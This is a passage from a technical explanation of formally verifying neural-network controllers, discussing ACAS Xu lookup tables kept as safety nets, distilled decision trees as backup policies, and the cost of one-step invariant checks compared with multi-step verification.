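Collision avoidance engineers have a similar problem in reverse, since they trust the original, a large table, and want to install a small neural copy of it. The tables of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, contain a value for every possible manoeuvre in every listed situation, and the system advises the manoeuvre with the highest value. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies this case in two open-source prototypes, one for horizontal and one for vertical advice.

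Each cell of a table can serve as a box for a network verifier, like the leaf of a tree. The verifier has to show that the network gives the table's advice throughout the cell or, if the advice changes within the cell, that it gives the advice found at one of the corners. Where the proof fails, the engineer can keep that part of the table in memory as a safety net that overrules the network. The complete system then follows the table everywhere without storing most of it. Damour and colleagues proposed combining networks with a table for ACAS Xu in 2021.

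Such a certificate can show only that the network is as good as the table, and every deviation counts as a fault. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that the ACAS Xu networks alert the aircraft earlier than the tables do. Earlier alerts may well be an improvement, but they still count as disagreement.

A verified tree could act as a backup in the same way. If the one-step check succeeds in most boxes of the invariant and fails in a few, the engineer can let the network act where the check succeeds and the tree act where it fails. The combined policy keeps the system in the invariant, because the network does so in its boxes and the tree does so everywhere. For the network that goes wrong at 0.49, the tree would take over from 0.49 to 0.5, and the system would be safe wherever in the start set it begins.

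### What the check costs

All these methods analyse the network, which distillation was meant to avoid, but they analyse it for only one step. A formula for 200 steps with an ACAS Xu network would contain 200 copies of the network, or 60,000 hidden units, whereas the one-step check contains 300. Worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of units, so the one-step check takes far less time in the worst case. It also avoids the errors that build up when a verifier follows the reachable states over many steps.

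The saving depends on having an invariant. A tree helps to find one, because a verifier can test many candidates on it with little computation. The invariant must also work for the network, and it may consist of thousands of boxes that each need their own query.

An invariant can come from a tree, a classical controller, or a barrier function, which is a formula from control theory that marks out a safe region. Marzari and colleagues point out that when engineers learn barrier functions from data, verifying them becomes a problem of its own. A distilled tree imitates the network, so its invariant is more likely to suit the network than one from an unrelated controller. If an engineer retrains the network, they can reuse the invariant and rerun only the one-step check, as long as the dynamics model and the safe set stay the same.

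The one-step check carries over the guarantee of safety but not the guarantee of reaching a goal. Proving that a car reaches the top of the hill requires a quantity that falls at every step, such as the number of steps the tree would still need from the current state. If every action of the network reduces this number by at least one, the network also reaches the top, and no later than the tree. A network that takes a different but equally good route could fail this second check.

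The closest published work from 2026 does not provide a certificate of bounded disagreement between a reinforcement-learning network and its distilled tree. The comparison of methods by Marzari and colleagues contains none, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since their survey covers verifying networks, not distillation. Farooq and Iqbal turned to simulation because their bound was vacuous. They suggest looking for tighter bounds in cases where the disagreements are confined to part of the state space.

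Such a certificate may also remain rare for a practical reason. A verifier that can prove agreement with the tree in every leaf can check the one-step condition instead. On the same invariant, the one-step condition accepts every network that the agreement check accepts, and many safe networks that the agreement check rejects.
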